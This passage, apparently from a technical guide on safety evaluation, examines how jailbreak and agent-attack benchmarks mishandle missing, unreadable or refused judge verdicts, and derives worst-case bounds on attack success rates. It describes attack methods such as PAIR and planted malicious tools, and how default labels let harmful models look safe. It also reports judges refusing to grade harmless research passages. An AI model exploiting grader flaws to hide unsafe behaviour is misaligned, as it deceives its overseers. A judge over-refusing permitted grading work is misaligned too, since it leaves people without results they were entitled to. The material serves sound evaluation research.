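In the same study, the MT-Bench parser's pattern was slightly too narrow for one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote the word "rating" inside the brackets before the number, and the parser could not read those replies. On ordinary answers without an attack, the parser could read between 32% and 72% of Haiku's replies, depending on how Gros and Gleave arranged the prompt. Unreadable replies can lower the measured attack success rate.

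This made it hard to interpret the defence that Gros and Gleave were testing, which presented the untrusted answer to the judge as the output of a software tool. With Haiku as the judge, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 61% with the defence. Unreadable replies may not explain the drop, because on ordinary answers the parser could read more of Haiku's replies with the defence than without it. But so many replies went unread that the comparison wasn't reliable enough to use, and they left the Haiku results out of their analysis.

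First-match parsing also occurs in safety software. PandaGuard, a library for testing jailbreak attacks and defences, includes its own version of the judge from PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. The judge is supposed to write its rating in double square brackets, but the parser takes the first whole number in either single or double brackets (Floyed, 2024, *Source code for panda_guard.role.judges.llm_based*). If, before giving its rating, the judge quotes a sentence from the response that ends with a bracketed footnote number, the parser stores that number as the rating. A response with footnotes is more likely to be a detailed answer than a refusal, and a quoted footnote 1 would give it the lowest rating on the scale.

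### Default labels in safety graders

If PandaGuard's parser finds no bracketed number, it checks whether the judge wrote "I cannot". If so, it stores a 10, the rating for a complete jailbreak. Otherwise it stores a 0. A judge's reply in the style of Claude Haiku 4.5, with the word "rating" inside the brackets, would therefore get a 0 however harmful the graded response was.

The judge's scale starts at 1, so a stored 0 almost certainly came from the default. Anyone with the raw ratings can find these items by searching for zeros. After the benchmark converts the ratings into successes and failures, the zeros look the same as genuine low ratings. The PAIR-style judge also prints no error message when it stores the default 0, although it prints one when it stores a 10 because of "I cannot".

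The 10 is harder to find because it is also a valid rating. The "I cannot" rule seems meant for judges that decline to grade harmful material, but it only matches keywords. If the judge omits the rating and quotes the assistant's refusal, "I cannot help with that", PandaGuard records the refusal as a complete jailbreak.

Other safety graders treat unreadable replies differently, according to StrongREJECT's *strong_reject.evaluate*, Promptfoo's *About the Grader* and *Scoring attacks* from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents. The table covers only behavior that the source code or documentation confirms.

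| Grader | Version or date | If the judge's output gives no usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PandaGuard, PAIR-style judge | Source file dated September 2024 | Stores 10 if the reply contains "I cannot", otherwise 0 |
| PandaGuard, topic check for the TAP attack | Same file | Assumes that the attack prompt still asks for the original task |
| StrongREJECT library | Online documentation, December 2026 | Tries the next judge model on its list |
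| Promptfoo red-team grader | Online documentation, December 2026 | Reports an error, separate from pass and fail |
| Strands Agents attack evaluator | Online documentation, December 2026 | Marks the attack as errored and leaves it out of the ASR |

Two papers could both report using "the PAIR judge" and still treat the same unreadable reply differently, because implementations of the judge differ. PandaGuard's version stores a 0, while the StrongREJECT library's version tries another judge model. Trying another model is usually better than storing a default label, but different judges may then have graded different items. The StrongREJECT documentation does not specify what the library returns if every judge model it tries fails.

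A judge's prompt, such as the yes-or-no prompt for HarmBench's classifier, doesn't show how the scoring code handles an unreadable reply. garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models, has a jailbreak detector that follows the judging rules of the JailbreakBench benchmark. It returns 1.0 for a harmful response and 0.0 for a safe one. A variant for longer conversations returns no value for turns that aren't part of the attack. The detector's documentation doesn't specify which of these results an unreadable reply produces. A team that uses either tool has to check the scoring code in the version it runs, and the simplest test is to feed the parser an empty string and a sentence of nonsense.

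A separate error category helps only if the analysis takes it into account. In Strands Agents, each attack has a state, which can be errored, and a `passed` field. The field is always True for errored attacks, and the documentation warns users to read the state instead. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks succeed and 15 are errored. The software excludes the errored attacks and reports an attack success rate of 20 out of 85, or 23.5%. An analyst who exports the results and counts every True as a successful defence gets 20%.

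Something similar can happen with NaN ("not a number"), a special value that many programs use for a missing score. The question-answering judge in PyTorch Geometric, a machine-learning library, may return NaN when it fails. The library's *torch geometric.llm.models.LLMJudge* tells users to skip these values when averaging scores. But in most programming languages, checking whether NaN is greater than or equal to a threshold returns false. If a safety benchmark converted its scores into successes and failures before removing the NaNs, it would count each one as a failed attack.

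Whether a stored 0 means "safe" depends on the tool. In Promptfoo, a score of 0 is a complete jailbreak and 1 is a full pass. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a benchmark for AI agents, also gives safe responses a 1. In these tools, defaulting to 0 when judging fails would raise the attack success rate. DataRobot avoids one such error by marking an item as inconclusive when a content filter blocks the judge call. Anyone who combines results from several tools needs to check what 0 means in each one before looking for suspicious zeros.

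Developers disagree about whether an unreadable judge reply should count as a result. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym keeps failed judge calls out of the scores, but if a reply arrives and the parser can't read it, *nemo_gym.judge* classifies this as a legitimate wrong answer. The eval_harness program raises an error instead. A comment in its code explains that a malformed judge reply is an infrastructure problem and that turning it into a 0 would hide bugs. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, leaves the item unscored, according to its *Scoring Policy*.

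NVIDIA's rule makes sense when the tested model wrote the unreadable text, because following a format can be part of the task and a model that ignores it has arguably failed. The rule is much harder to defend when a judge wrote the text, because the tested model has no control over how the judge formats its reply. In a safety benchmark, the rule could also improve the tested model's score when the judge makes a mistake, since a "wrong answer" may count as a 0 in the ASR.

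A permissive default is easier to justify in a live service than in a benchmark. LiteLLM can use a judge to filter requests and responses while users wait, and it blocks them only if it can read the verdict and the score is below the threshold. Letting text through when the verdict is unreadable is risky, but if LiteLLM blocked it instead, a faulty judge could block every user. In a benchmark, no user is waiting, so the pipeline can save the raw reply, leave the label blank and grade the item again later.

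## Judges that refuse to grade harmful material

To grade a jailbreak, a judge has to read a harmful request and sometimes a harmful answer. Many models decline to process such text, and some providers run filters that block it. In a *judge refusal*, the judge declines to grade an item or its provider's filter blocks it, so the item has no verdict even though the API and parser are working.

### Recognising a judge refusal

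According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives with the normal status code 200, usually empty content, and a stop reason (a field explaining why the model stopped writing) of "refusal". Another field can name the policy area, such as "bio" or "cyber". Malware development falls under "cyber", so a judge prompt containing the keylogger code from the earlier example could trigger a refusal. A parser that looks for "yes" in the empty content stores a 0.

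Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a team monitoring only error rates won't see these refusals, because they aren't errors. A refusal can also arrive after the judge has written part of its reply. Anthropic advises discarding this fragment because it is incomplete. Benchmarks should do the same, because a loose parsing rule might match a word in it that looks like a verdict.

| What happened | What the code receives | What helps |
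|---|---|---|
| Judge refusal | Status 200, empty or partial content, a refusal stop reason | Another judge or a person |
| Outage | Usually a status code in the 500s | Waiting and retrying |
| Format error | Status 200 and a finished reply that the parser can't read | A better parser or judge prompt |
| Refusal by the target model | Status 200 and a readable verdict of "safe" | Nothing, because the verdict is correct |

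Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate stop reason, `max_tokens`, for replies cut off at the length limit. Other providers use different labels for a refusal. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of how consistently judges answer, lists `content_filter` for services that follow OpenAI's format and `SAFETY` or `RECITATION` for Google. Code that recognises only one provider's label will report no refusals for the others. A judge can also refuse in ordinary prose, and that refusal appears only in the text of the reply.

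Some judge refusals are unrelated to harmful material. Anthropic's filters also decline requests for a model's internal reasoning, and a JSON field named `reasoning` is a common trigger. Many judge prompts ask for a field like that. Anthropic does not recommend a fallback model for these refusals and advises changing the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation instead.

A faulty judge can also make it look as if the target model refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse biology research prompts. In a follow-up run, a judge called Palmyra X5 applied the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the responses it graded. The benchmark's main definition counts that label as a refusal. The researchers inspected the affected responses, found long technical answers, and stopped counting the label as a refusal in this run. The judge mislabelled the responses rather than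 declining to grade them, but the effect on the target models' results would have been much the same.

### Verdicts that go missing because of what they would have said

A judge that refuses to grade harmful text loses verdicts mainly where the attack succeeded most clearly. Suppose the target model writes a working keylogger and the provider's filter blocks the judge call because it contains malware. The pipeline stores a 0, the score for "safe". If the target model had refused, the filter would have been less likely to block the call, and the judge would probably have returned "safe", which is also stored as a 0.

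Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". The graded items are a poor guide to the ungraded ones. Running more items doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Studies of other tasks show that refusals depend on content. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), models had to rewrite hateful text in neutral language, and the texts they refused were generally more toxic than the average in each dataset. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. The provider attributed nearly all of the model's refusals to cyber content. A safety benchmark whose judge had a similar filter could lose most of its hacking verdicts and keep nearly all the others.

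The most direct evidence from a safety benchmark is less clear-cut. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares how often open-weight models refuse harmful requests in English and in Somali. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to grade 34 of 800 items, which a native-speaking author then labelled by hand. The target model had refused all 12 of the English items. Of the 22 Somali items, it had refused 2 and complied with 3. The other 17 were labelled unclear, a category that covers empty, off-topic and garbled responses.

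Only 3 of the 34 declined items were therefore clear cases of compliance, which doesn't fit the idea that judges decline mainly when an attack has succeeded. In the English items, the request itself probably triggered the judge's refusal, because a target's refusal rarely contains anything objectionable. Even so, a default label of "refused" would have made the models look safer in Somali than they were, because it would have been right for every declined English item but wrong for 20 of the 22 Somali ones.

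### Refusals triggered by the request or by the response

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) documented a case where the request alone seems to have been enough to make the judge refuse. They compared versions of their small Brazilian Portuguese model with four others, using tests that included a Portuguese version of MT-Bench judged by Claude. Claude declined to score two of the six safety items for all six models. The pipeline skipped the missing scores, so the category average rested on four items, and the report did not mention this.

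Menezes and colleagues then searched the project's older results for the refusal stop reason and found the same problem in all eight files judged by then. The averages over the scored items were correct, so the team changed only the presentation, which now shows how many items were scored in each cell and how many refusals the judge gave for each model. Their main safety result came from a separate 218-item test that did not depend on this judge.

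The six models' averages on the four remaining items ranged from 1.00 to 9.75 out of 10, so their answers must have differed a great deal. Yet the judge declined the same two items every time, which strongly suggests that it was reacting to the requests rather than the models' answers.

When the request itself triggers the judge's refusal, the same items are lost for every target model. The comparison between models is still fair, but it covers only the requests the judge accepts. These are probably the milder ones, and two models that handle mild requests equally well may differ on severe ones. If a benchmark stored a 0 for each declined item, every model's ASR would shrink by the same proportion, so their ranking would not change.

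When a judge refuses to grade responses because they are harmful, comparisons between models become biased. Suppose two target models each comply with 30 of 100 attacks. The first writes complete, working instructions, and the judge declines to grade 20 of them. The second gives vaguer help, and the judge grades everything. If ungraded responses are labeled "safe" by default, the first model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% and the second has 30%, so the more dangerous model looks safer. Excluding the ungraded responses raises the first model's ASR only to 12.5%.

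A team can often tell whether the request or the response caused the judge to decline by comparing the declined items across target models. If the lists match, the requests are the likely cause. If they differ, and the models that comply more often lose more verdicts, the responses probably matter. The team can check by resending a declined request to the judge with a bland refusal in place of the real response. If the judge still declines, the request alone was enough. Some cases will be mixed, because a filter checks both texts together and may pass a borderline request only when the response is harmless.

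### Different judges, same prompts

Bellibatlu and colleagues found large differences between judges that received identical prompts. In one task, which was not a safety test, they asked 25 judges which of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of the calls and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other 22 judges declined none.

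Of 1,000 calls to Sonnet, 583 returned verdicts, 249 returned refusals and 168 returned unreadable replies. A pipeline that counted the refusals as unreadable replies would report a format failure rate of 41.7%. Among the calls Sonnet did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%. A team that saw only the higher figure might spend days on its parser, although most of the missing verdicts were refusals.

Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that analysing only the answered items is a form of selection on an outcome. They test whether rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdict, but rewording can also change whether the judge answers at all, so dropping the unanswered items discards part of the effect they want to measure. A benchmark that compares target models has the same problem if a model's responses affect whether the judge answers, because those responses then partly determine which items are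 analysed.

Comparing models only on items that the judge graded for all of them solves only part of the problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a similar check on the 187 of 250 items that Sonnet, Opus and Haiku all answered under both wordings. Their estimates barely changed, so the difference between the three judges did not come from answering different items. The check can't show what Sonnet would have decided on the items it declined, so they also report worst-case bounds.

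### Measured refusal rates

Few safety benchmarks publish a refusal rate for their judge. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests whether models keep refusing unsafe medical requests over several turns. In contrast to the cases above, its GPT-4o judge returned a valid verdict for all 12,000 responses, with up to eight attempts allowed after temporary API failures.

| Judge | Material | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in Manacá | Six safety items in Portuguese | 2 of 6 for every target model |
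| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in SomaliBench Eval | Harmful requests in English and Somali | 4.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in JudgeSense | COVID-19 research passages | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in JudgeSense | The same passages | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in JudgeSense | The same passages | None |
| GPT-4o, in TAF-MED | Conversations about medical self-treatment | None |

Sonnet 4.5 declined far more of the harmless research passages than of the openly harmful requests. A filter that reacts strongly to biological topics would explain this, though the two studies don't establish the cause. A judge's refusal rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another. Only Claude judges have rates above zero in the table, but this may be partly because Anthropic's API marks refusals clearly, while refusals written in prose are easier to overlook.

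Refusal and block rates can also rise or fall with a new model version. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles hidden in stories, the provider's filter blocked 206 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5 and 585 of 600 by Fable 5.1. In GlobeBench, the refusal rate fell from 80% to 41% between the same two versions. Both studies used these models as targets, but judge calls would presumably pass through similar filters. A team would need to measure the judge's refusal rate on its own benchmark, and again after every change of judge.

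### Ways to fill the gaps

Resending a refused request to the same judge usually won't help. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health benchmark, two Claude models under test refused some conversations and refused them again when the researchers repeated the requests.

Some pipelines don't try to recover the verdict. *Residual Paving* (2026) stores "harmful" when its judge's prompt is invalid, the opposite of the usual default. This avoids hiding successful attacks, but the label still doesn't come from the judge, and it would have been wrong for all 12 declined English items in SomaliBench Eval. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* excludes items with no judge label, which avoids made-up verdicts but doesn't solve the selection problem.

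A second judge can often grade what the first one declined. The two Claude models in HealthBench-Psych refused 10 and 3 of 610 conversations, with no overlap, so even a second model from the same company might be able to grade the refused items. Anthropic's API can automatically pass a declined request to another model, but only if the client turns this option on. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the API's model field named Fable 5 on all 1,945 refused items, so no other model had handled them. Even with the option on, the API returns the original refusal if the backup model is overloaded or over its rate limit. The number of missing verdicts could then depend on how busy the service was.

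Using a second judge also means that different items get different graders. The three judges in HealthBench-Psych ranked 20 models almost identically, but one gave scores 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524 and another gave scores 0.045 below it. If a more lenient second judge grades all the most harmful responses, the ASR will be too low in the cases that matter most. To measure the difference, the second judge should also grade a random sample of items that the first one graded. Grading everything with the second judge would give every item the same grader, but it costs more. Menezes and colleagues wanted to add a judge from another model family but lacked the API budget.

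A team can also avoid a provider's filter by running an open safety classifier on its own computers, but results are mixed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with human labels on 97 responses and found 94.8% agreement. All five errors were safe responses that the classifier had counted as successful attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also ran Llama Guard 3 but found its output unusable and left it out. Switching to a classifier may therefore replace missing verdicts with wrong ones, and the new ASR will be hard to compare with older results unless the team regrades those too.

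Human grading is the most convincing remedy when there are only a few dozen declined items, as in SomaliBench Eval. It is slow, exposes people to harmful material, and can still leave gaps. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, two raters labelled 300 responses and disagreed on 34, which the researchers excluded. People may also apply a stricter or looser standard than the judge, so they too should grade some items that the judge was willing to grade.

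All these remedies require a record of which items the judge declined and who graded them instead. SomaliBench Eval marks its 34 hand-labelled items as human-graded in the same field that normally names the judge model. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) study harm caused by AI agents. Next to each detection rate, they also report coverage, the share of items that received any verdict. One of their judges found too little evidence to decide on 26 of 75 browser episodes, and they count these as abstentions, not as findings of no harm.

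## How far missing verdicts can lower the measured rate

A team that knows which items have no verdict can calculate how much the missing verdicts could have changed the ASR. The team fixes $N$, the number of *planned items*, before the run. The judge labels $u$ of these items harmful and $s$ safe, and the other $m$ verdicts are missing, so $N = u + s + m$. Items with a default label count towards $m$, not $s$.

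### Rates and worst-case bounds

Storing a 0 for every missing verdict and dividing by all planned items gives the *zero-filled rate*. Dividing by only the items that have verdicts gives the *verdict-only rate*.

$$\text{zero-filled rate} = \frac{u}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{verdict-only rate} = \frac{u}{u+s}$$

Each of these is right only under some assumption about responses that nobody graded. The *worst-case bounds* need no such assumption. They are the rates that would result if every missing verdict had been "safe" and if every one had been "harmful":

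$$\frac{u}{N} \;\le\; \mathrm{ASR} \;\le\; \frac{u+m}{N}$$

The lower bound is the zero-filled rate, so a pipeline that stores 0s for missing verdicts reports the lowest ASR that the remaining verdicts allow, which is the best possible result for the target model. The bounds are $m/N$ apart, so losing 10% of the verdicts leaves a range of 10 percentage points. The verdict-only rate always lies between the bounds.

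*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) gives real numbers from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests whether AI agents call a malicious tool that an attacker has planted. ASB uses no judge and decides success by searching the transcript for the attacker's goal. One agent ran on the open model Mistral-Nemo-12B with a defence that puts markers around the user's task. In a target-side failure, the code that formats messages for the model rejected 71 of 400 requests. Of the other 329 attacks, 120 succeeded. ASB scored the rejected requests as failed attacks and reported an ASR of 30.0%. The verdict-only rate was 36.5%, and the bounds ran from 30.0% to 47.8%.

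ASB reported 30.5% for the same agent without the defence, so the defence seemed to make no difference. But on the 320 items that reached the model in every run, the ASR was 30.3% without the defence and 35.6% with it. The undefended agent lost only 4 items, which puts its ASR between 30.5% and 31.5%. The defence therefore changed the ASR by between −1.5 and +17.3 points. These bounds show only that the defence can't have helped much on these items, and it may have done nothing or made the agent easier to attack.

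In four other runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests and ASB reported an ASR of 0%. The bounds for those runs are 0% and 100%.

### When dropping missing items works

Suppose the judge would label a share $p$ of the items harmful if it graded everything, and each harmful verdict has a chance $q$ of going missing. The judge would then give $Np$ harmful verdicts, of which $Np(1-q)$ should arrive. Dividing by $N$ gives the expected zero-filled rate:

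$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{u}{N}\right] = p(1-q)$$

The rate falls by the same proportion as the harmful verdicts. Lost safe verdicts don't appear in the formula, because a stored 0 is the right label for them. They do affect the verdict-only rate. If each safe verdict has a chance $r$ of going missing, the verdict-only rate in a large run is about

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, this equals $p$ only when $q = r$. Dropping the missing items therefore corrects the rate only if items go missing at the same rate whatever their label.

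Two hypothetical runs of 400 items each show the difference. In both, a judge that graded every item would label 120 harmful, for an ASR of 30%. In one run, the items are graded in random order and the judge's quota runs out after 240. In the other, the judge declines to grade half of the harmful responses and 5% of the safe ones, perhaps because of its provider's content filter.

| | Quota runs out | Judge declines by content |
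|---|---|---|
| Harmful verdicts ($u$) | 72 | 60 |
| Safe verdicts ($s$) | 168 | 266 |
| Missing verdicts ($m$) | 160 | 74 |
| Zero-filled rate | 18% | 15% |
| Verdict-only rate | 30% | 18.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | 18% to 58% | 15% to 33.5% |

The counts are expected values. Chance would move $u$ in the quota run by about 4 or 5 in either direction, and the verdict-only rate by about 2 percentage points.

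The run with the declining judge loses less than half as many verdicts as the other run, but dropping them still leaves an error of almost 12 points. A low share of missing verdicts therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict-only rate is close to the correct rate. The bounds contain the correct 30% in both runs.

Dropping items can also make the ASR too high if the lost verdicts are mostly safe, as with the English items in SomaliBench Eval. If a judge lost half of the safe verdicts in the 400-item example and none of the harmful ones, the zero-filled rate would be correct at 30% and the verdict-only rate would be 46%. A team can't tell from the counts alone which of these situations it is in.

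### Item order when a quota runs out

Dropping items with missing verdicts works in the quota example only because the items were in random order. Benchmark files often group items by category, and if the quota runs out while a script is reading such a file from top to bottom, the missing verdicts will be in the last categories.

Suppose the 400 items fall into four categories of 100, and the judge would find 10 harmful responses about fraud, 20 about harassment, 30 about weapons and 60 about malware. With a quota of 240 calls, the judge grades all of the fraud and harassment items, 40 of the weapons items and no malware items. It should return about 42 harmful verdicts, which gives a zero-filled rate of 10.5% and a verdict-only rate of 17.5%. Malware, the model's worst category, has a zero-filled ASR of 0%. If the file lists the categories in the opposite order, the same quota gives a verdict-only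 rate of about 41%.

The order in which the script grades the target models also matters. Say the judge would give model A an ASR of 25% and model B an ASR of 40%, with 400 responses each. The script grades all of A's responses first, and the API credit runs out after 600 calls. B loses half of its verdicts, its zero-filled rate drops to about 20%, and it looks safer than A. If the script alternated between the models, each would lose a quarter of its verdicts. The rates would be about 19% for A and 30% for B, which are both too low but rank the models correctly. When A is graded first, the bounds show that the ranking is uncertain, because A's ASR is 25% and B's could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

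*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind outside safety testing, caused by unreadable verdicts instead of a quota. The system answers questions about medicines in several modes. Two of these modes swap ranks depending on whether unreadable judge verdicts are dropped or counted as "No" over all 3,772 questions. One mode had 47–50% unreadable verdicts and the other had 30–35%. The mode with more unreadable verdicts must lead when they are dropped, because counting them as "No" lowers its score by a larger proportion.

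### A pass rule for a fixed limit

Some teams set a limit that the ASR must not exceed, for example 5% before a model's release. If the limit is $T$, a result is safe from missing verdicts only if the upper bound stays within it:

$$\frac{u+m}{N} \le T \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad m \le TN - u$$

With a limit of 5% and 400 items, a model can pass with at most 20 harmful responses. If the judge has found 12, the result can pass only if at most 8 verdicts are missing. With 9 missing, the upper bound on the harmful rate is 5.25%, so the result does not pass.

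Runs with many more missing verdicts would pass under the other two rates. With 12 harmful verdicts, the verdict-only rate stays at or below 5% with up to 160 verdicts missing, since 12 of the remaining 240 is exactly 5%. The zero-filled rate is 3% however many are missing, even if the judge returned only those 12 verdicts.

A result clearly fails if $u/N$ is above the limit. If the result is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail, the team needs more verdicts but may not need all of them. Each missing item graded safe lowers the upper bound, and each one graded harmful raises the lower bound. If 20 verdicts are missing in the example, the model passes once 12 of them come back safe and fails once 9 come back harmful, so the team can stop regrading at either point.

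For benchmarks that allow several attempts per request, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of the ASR that counts a request as a success if any response to it passes the evaluator. Under that definition, $u$ is the number of requests with at least one harmful verdict, and $m$ is the number with no harmful verdict and at least one missing one. A low failure rate per call can then leave many requests unresolved. With five responses per request and 2% of judge calls failing independently, almost 10% of the requests without a harmful verdict would be missing at least one verdict. That is about 37 requests in the example, more than the 8 that the rule allows.

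### Sampling error and judge error

The bounds apply only to the items in the benchmark. If a team treats those items as a sample of all the attacks a model might face, it also has to account for sampling error. Even with no missing verdicts, 12 harmful responses out of 400 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%, so a model that passes the 5% rule on these items might still exceed the limit on similar ones.

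A larger benchmark narrows the confidence interval but not the bounds. If 40% of the verdicts are missing, the bounds are 40 points apart whether the benchmark has 400 items or 4,000. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, separates the sampling problem, which more data can reduce, from the identification problem, which remains however much data of the same kind a researcher collects.

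The bounds also assume that every verdict received is correct. Nguyen and colleagues used several automatic evaluators to assess jailbreaks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu. The study's main results calculate every rate over the planned 50 requests per model. A keyword check counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria counted 4 (2.7%). Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success, since the keyword check only looks for the absence of refusal phrases. Bounds on missing verdicts would not reveal such a disagreement.

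Correcting for judge error requires information beyond the counts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which the researchers estimated from human labels. At a precision of 0.8, an ASR of 30% would become 24%. This correction lowers the rate, while recovering lost harmful verdicts raises it, so making only one of the two adjustments may leave a team with a less accurate rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives bounds for labels that may be wrong rather than missing. Those bounds require validated minimum values for how reliably the labelling model recognises positive and negative cases, whereas the bounds for missing verdicts require only $u$, $m$ and $N$.

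### Conventions in published work

Published datasets and papers handle missing verdicts in incompatible ways, and the headline number rarely shows which convention it follows.

ASB scores a failed run as zero, the same as an unsuccessful attack, because its scorer has no separate value for failed runs. Bounite and Iklassov point out that this can benefit the developer of a defence, because a defence that makes the server reject requests gets credit for stopping those attacks. They add a third verdict, "inconclusive", and report the share of inconclusive cases next to every ASR. If an agent received the request and called no tool, they still count the attack as unsuccessful, because the agent did respond to it.

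Many other projects drop the missing items. The Stanford AIMS Lab page for one such dataset, h4rm3l, still shows "100% observed". This is the percentage of cells observed in a table with one row per model and one column per prompt. The dataset covers 113 attack programs, so a cell could presumably count as observed even if the judge gave no usable verdict on some of that cell's attacks. A reader can't calculate bounds from such a page because it doesn't give $m$.

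Setia and colleagues also drop items when they compare two scorers. They exclude any row on which either scorer abstained, but their tables show how many rows remain.

However, a total may not be enough, because losses can differ between target models. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges that grade AI agents' tool calls, kept 53,608 of 57,120 records, or 93.8%. It lost the rest for several reasons, including judge calls that still returned nothing after two retries. For SmolLM3-3B, one of the models whose tool calls it graded, losses reached 15.6%. A safety benchmark with the same pattern would need a separate $m$ for each target model.

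Nguyen and colleagues divide by the planned number of requests, $N$, which makes rates easier to compare because 0.32 always means 16 of the same 50 requests. But if some verdicts are missing, this gives the same rate as zero-filling. The convention is sound only if the paper states the number of missing verdicts, $m$, so that readers can add $m/N$ to get the upper bound.

On scales that include negative scores, storing a 0 for a missing verdict can raise a model's average. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, asked models to solve mystery stories and deducted points for accusing the wrong character. They could not score 3 of the 70 runs and left those out of the averages. On the second story, Kimi K3 averaged −8.0 over four scorable runs. Scoring the fifth as 0 would have raised its average to −6.4.

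Putting missing verdicts in a separate category can also distort a score if the formula treats that category as an ordinary label. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that if their consistency measure counted refusals as a third label, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Very few studies publish a worst-case range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gives one for Gemini 3 Flash because many of that judge's replies were unreadable. The study measures how often safety judges change their verdict when someone rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. In one round of tests, rewording changed between 3.2% and 17.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. The figures for the other three judges in that round were 1.9%, 2.8% and 4.0%. A single number would not have shown that Gemini 3 Flash could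 be more stable than one of them or much less stable than all three.

### When the bounds are too wide

Worst-case bounds come from survey research, where some people never answer the questionnaire. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces them back at least to Birnbaum and Sirken in 1950 and credits Manski with popularizing them in economics from 1990. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that when people don't respond, an exact figure for the population usually depends on untestable assumptions, but bounds on that figure are still available.

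Coppock and colleagues note that these bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. They also give a version for any outcome with a minimum and maximum value, where the width is the range of the scale times the missing share. In the Manacá study, the judge scored answers from 1 to 10 and declined to score two of the six safety items, so the bounds on each model's safety average are 3 points apart. Over all six items, the best model would average between 6.8 and 9.8 and the worst between 1.0 and 4.0, so the missing scores could not reverse their order.

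The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. Coppock and colleagues agree that they tend to be "wide and not very informative" when many outcomes are missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) makes the same criticism of bounds that rest on minimal assumptions. The problem is worse when comparing two models, because the widths of their bounds add up. If each model loses 5% of its verdicts, the bounds on the difference between their ASRs span 10 percentage points, more than many of the differences that papers report.

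The objection is a good reason not to publish bounds alone, but a weaker reason to leave them out. A range of 18% to 58% fairly describes a run that lost 40% of its verdicts, and any narrower range would depend on an assumption about why they were lost. Bounds can also be enough to answer a question when few verdicts are missing or the effect is large. Bounite and Iklassov found five effects of defences that were too large for a change in random seed to explain, and all five held under the worst possible treatment of the inconclusive cases.

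A team can often narrow the bounds cheaply by grading a random sample of the missing items in another way. Survey researchers have done this since the 1940s, when Hansen and Hurwitz proposed following up a postal survey with interviews of some of the people who hadn't replied. In the earlier example with 74 declined items, 60 of them harmful, a person might grade 20 chosen at random and find 16 harmful. Applying that 80% to all 74 gives an estimated ASR of

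$$\frac{60 + 0.8 \times 74}{400} = 29.8\%$$

The correct rate is 30%, compared with the verdict-only rate of 18.4%. Sampling adds an error of roughly 3 points either way, while the bounds were 18.5 points apart. If the person can't decide on 2 of the 20 items, worst-case bounds for those 2 widen the estimate by less than 2 points.

This method works no matter how much the missing items differ from the graded ones. It assumes that the follow-up gives the label the original judge would have given, an assumption Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A stricter or more lenient second grader violates it. The sample also has to be random, because the items easiest to regrade may not be typical of the rest.

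*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* proposes a way to narrow the bounds without new labels, using a language model's guess for every item, including those with a missing outcome. Among items with the same true outcome and other known facts, the guess must be unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. This requirement is hard to defend for a judge whose provider filters content, because the wording that triggers the filter may also influence the guess.

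Losing fewer verdicts is better than any of these corrections. In the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary between identical calls, only about 76% of one judge's replies were readable, partly because its reasoning budget was very small. The study found no sign that the failures were concentrated on particular prompts, but an ASR based on those replies would still have had bounds about 24 points apart. In the main study, the API forced every reply into a fixed format, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark, which puts the bounds at most 0.2 points apart.

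## Checking run status and item counts

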